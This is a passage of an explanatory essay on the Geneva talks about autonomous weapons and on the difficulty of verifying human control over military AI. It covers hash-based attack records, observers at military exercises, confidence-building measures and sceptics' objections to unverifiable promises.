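Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a 128-state convention on inhumane weapons. Decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them. In September, American and Russian opposition left it in doubt whether the talks would agree on a document (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). In mid-November, both countries still looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

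After 13 years of discussion, the members nevertheless agreed on 21 November to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. Members got a faster timetable by leaving open whether the rules will be binding.

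Even a binding treaty might leave out most AI agents. The convention deals with weapons, so an agent that defends a network or ranks targets for a headquarters could fall outside the new rules, just as it arguably falls outside the Pentagon's directive.

### Why human control is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors had physical objects to examine. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Trained people on both sides could repeat the measurement and get the same result.

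AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do by examining its internals, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet provide evidence that most experts would accept. They add that private companies now lead AI development and that the technology can change during a negotiation.

A rule about human approval is harder still to check, because the difference between a compliant weapon and a banned one may be a single setting. A Patriot battery looks the same in semi-automatic mode as in automatic mode. After an inspector saw a drone wait for permission, its owner could install software the next day that removed that step. Even if the drone always required approval, the inspector would not know whether the person giving it had read anything first.

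### Partial checks

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control after an attack without exposing military secrets. The basic idea works like this:

1. The weapon system records what the operator saw and did, with the time of each step.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one detail of the record would produce a different hash.
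3. The military sends only the hash to an international body, which can't reconstruct the record from it.
4. If someone later disputes the attack, the military has to show the record to inspectors. They compute the hash again, and a mismatch means that somebody altered the record.

This would make it hard to invent a careful review after a disaster. It could also reveal dilution, since the record would show how long the operator looked at the target. But it can't detect a record that was false from the start, or an attack by a weapon that kept no record. A military might also refuse to show the record, though refusing would look suspicious.

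Less technical checks could supplement it:

| Check | What it could reveal | How a military could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign observers at exercises | How many targets each reviewer handles | Use other procedures in war |
| Published staffing and training figures | Whether there are enough trained reviewers | Give the reviewers other work |
| Shared testing standards | What a system must pass before use | Waive the tests |
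| Reports of accidents | Failures that might look like attacks | Stay silent |

Observers at a military exercise could calculate how much time officers had to review each target. If the exercise produced 1,000 targets in a day and five officers reviewed them in eight-hour shifts, the officers had less than two and a half minutes per target on average. There is a precedent for admitting observers, since rival armies in Europe accepted them at large exercises during the later Cold War.

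Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for full AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. Unofficial contacts may help prepare such measures. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, for instance, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps the two countries could take.

### Does each side gain from a careful rival?

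The United States benefited when Stanislav Petrov decided that the Soviet missile warning of 1983 was false. A country can't protect itself from a rival's software errors by improving its own software, so it has a direct interest in the rival having someone who can stop an attack. American officials reasoned similarly when they publicised coded locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and for attacks that could start a war, and weaker once fighting has begun. A commander would welcome a requirement that enemy drones wait for human approval, but mainly because the delay would make them easier to beat. Each side then wants the rule to apply only to the other, which is the usual problem of an arms race.

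Sceptics reply that a promise no one can verify restrains only the states that choose to keep it. The 1936 submarine protocol had clear wording and dozens of signatories, and it still failed early in the Second World War. Sceptics can add that journalists, courts and legislators would probably discover some American violations, while Chinese ones could stay secret for decades. An American president who believed that would have a defensible reason to refuse any rule that mattered in combat.

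The sceptics are probably right about approval of each strike. They are less persuasive about nuclear launch, because each government would want to keep control whatever the other did and so would gain little by cheating. Between those cases, limited openness could help even if nobody can enforce a promise. Part of the competitive pressure comes from a belief that the other side has already stopped checking its machines. An American officer who had watched Chinese reviewers at work in an exercise would have some evidence about whether that is true. But if the officer reported that the reviewers approved everything in seconds, the pressure could increase.
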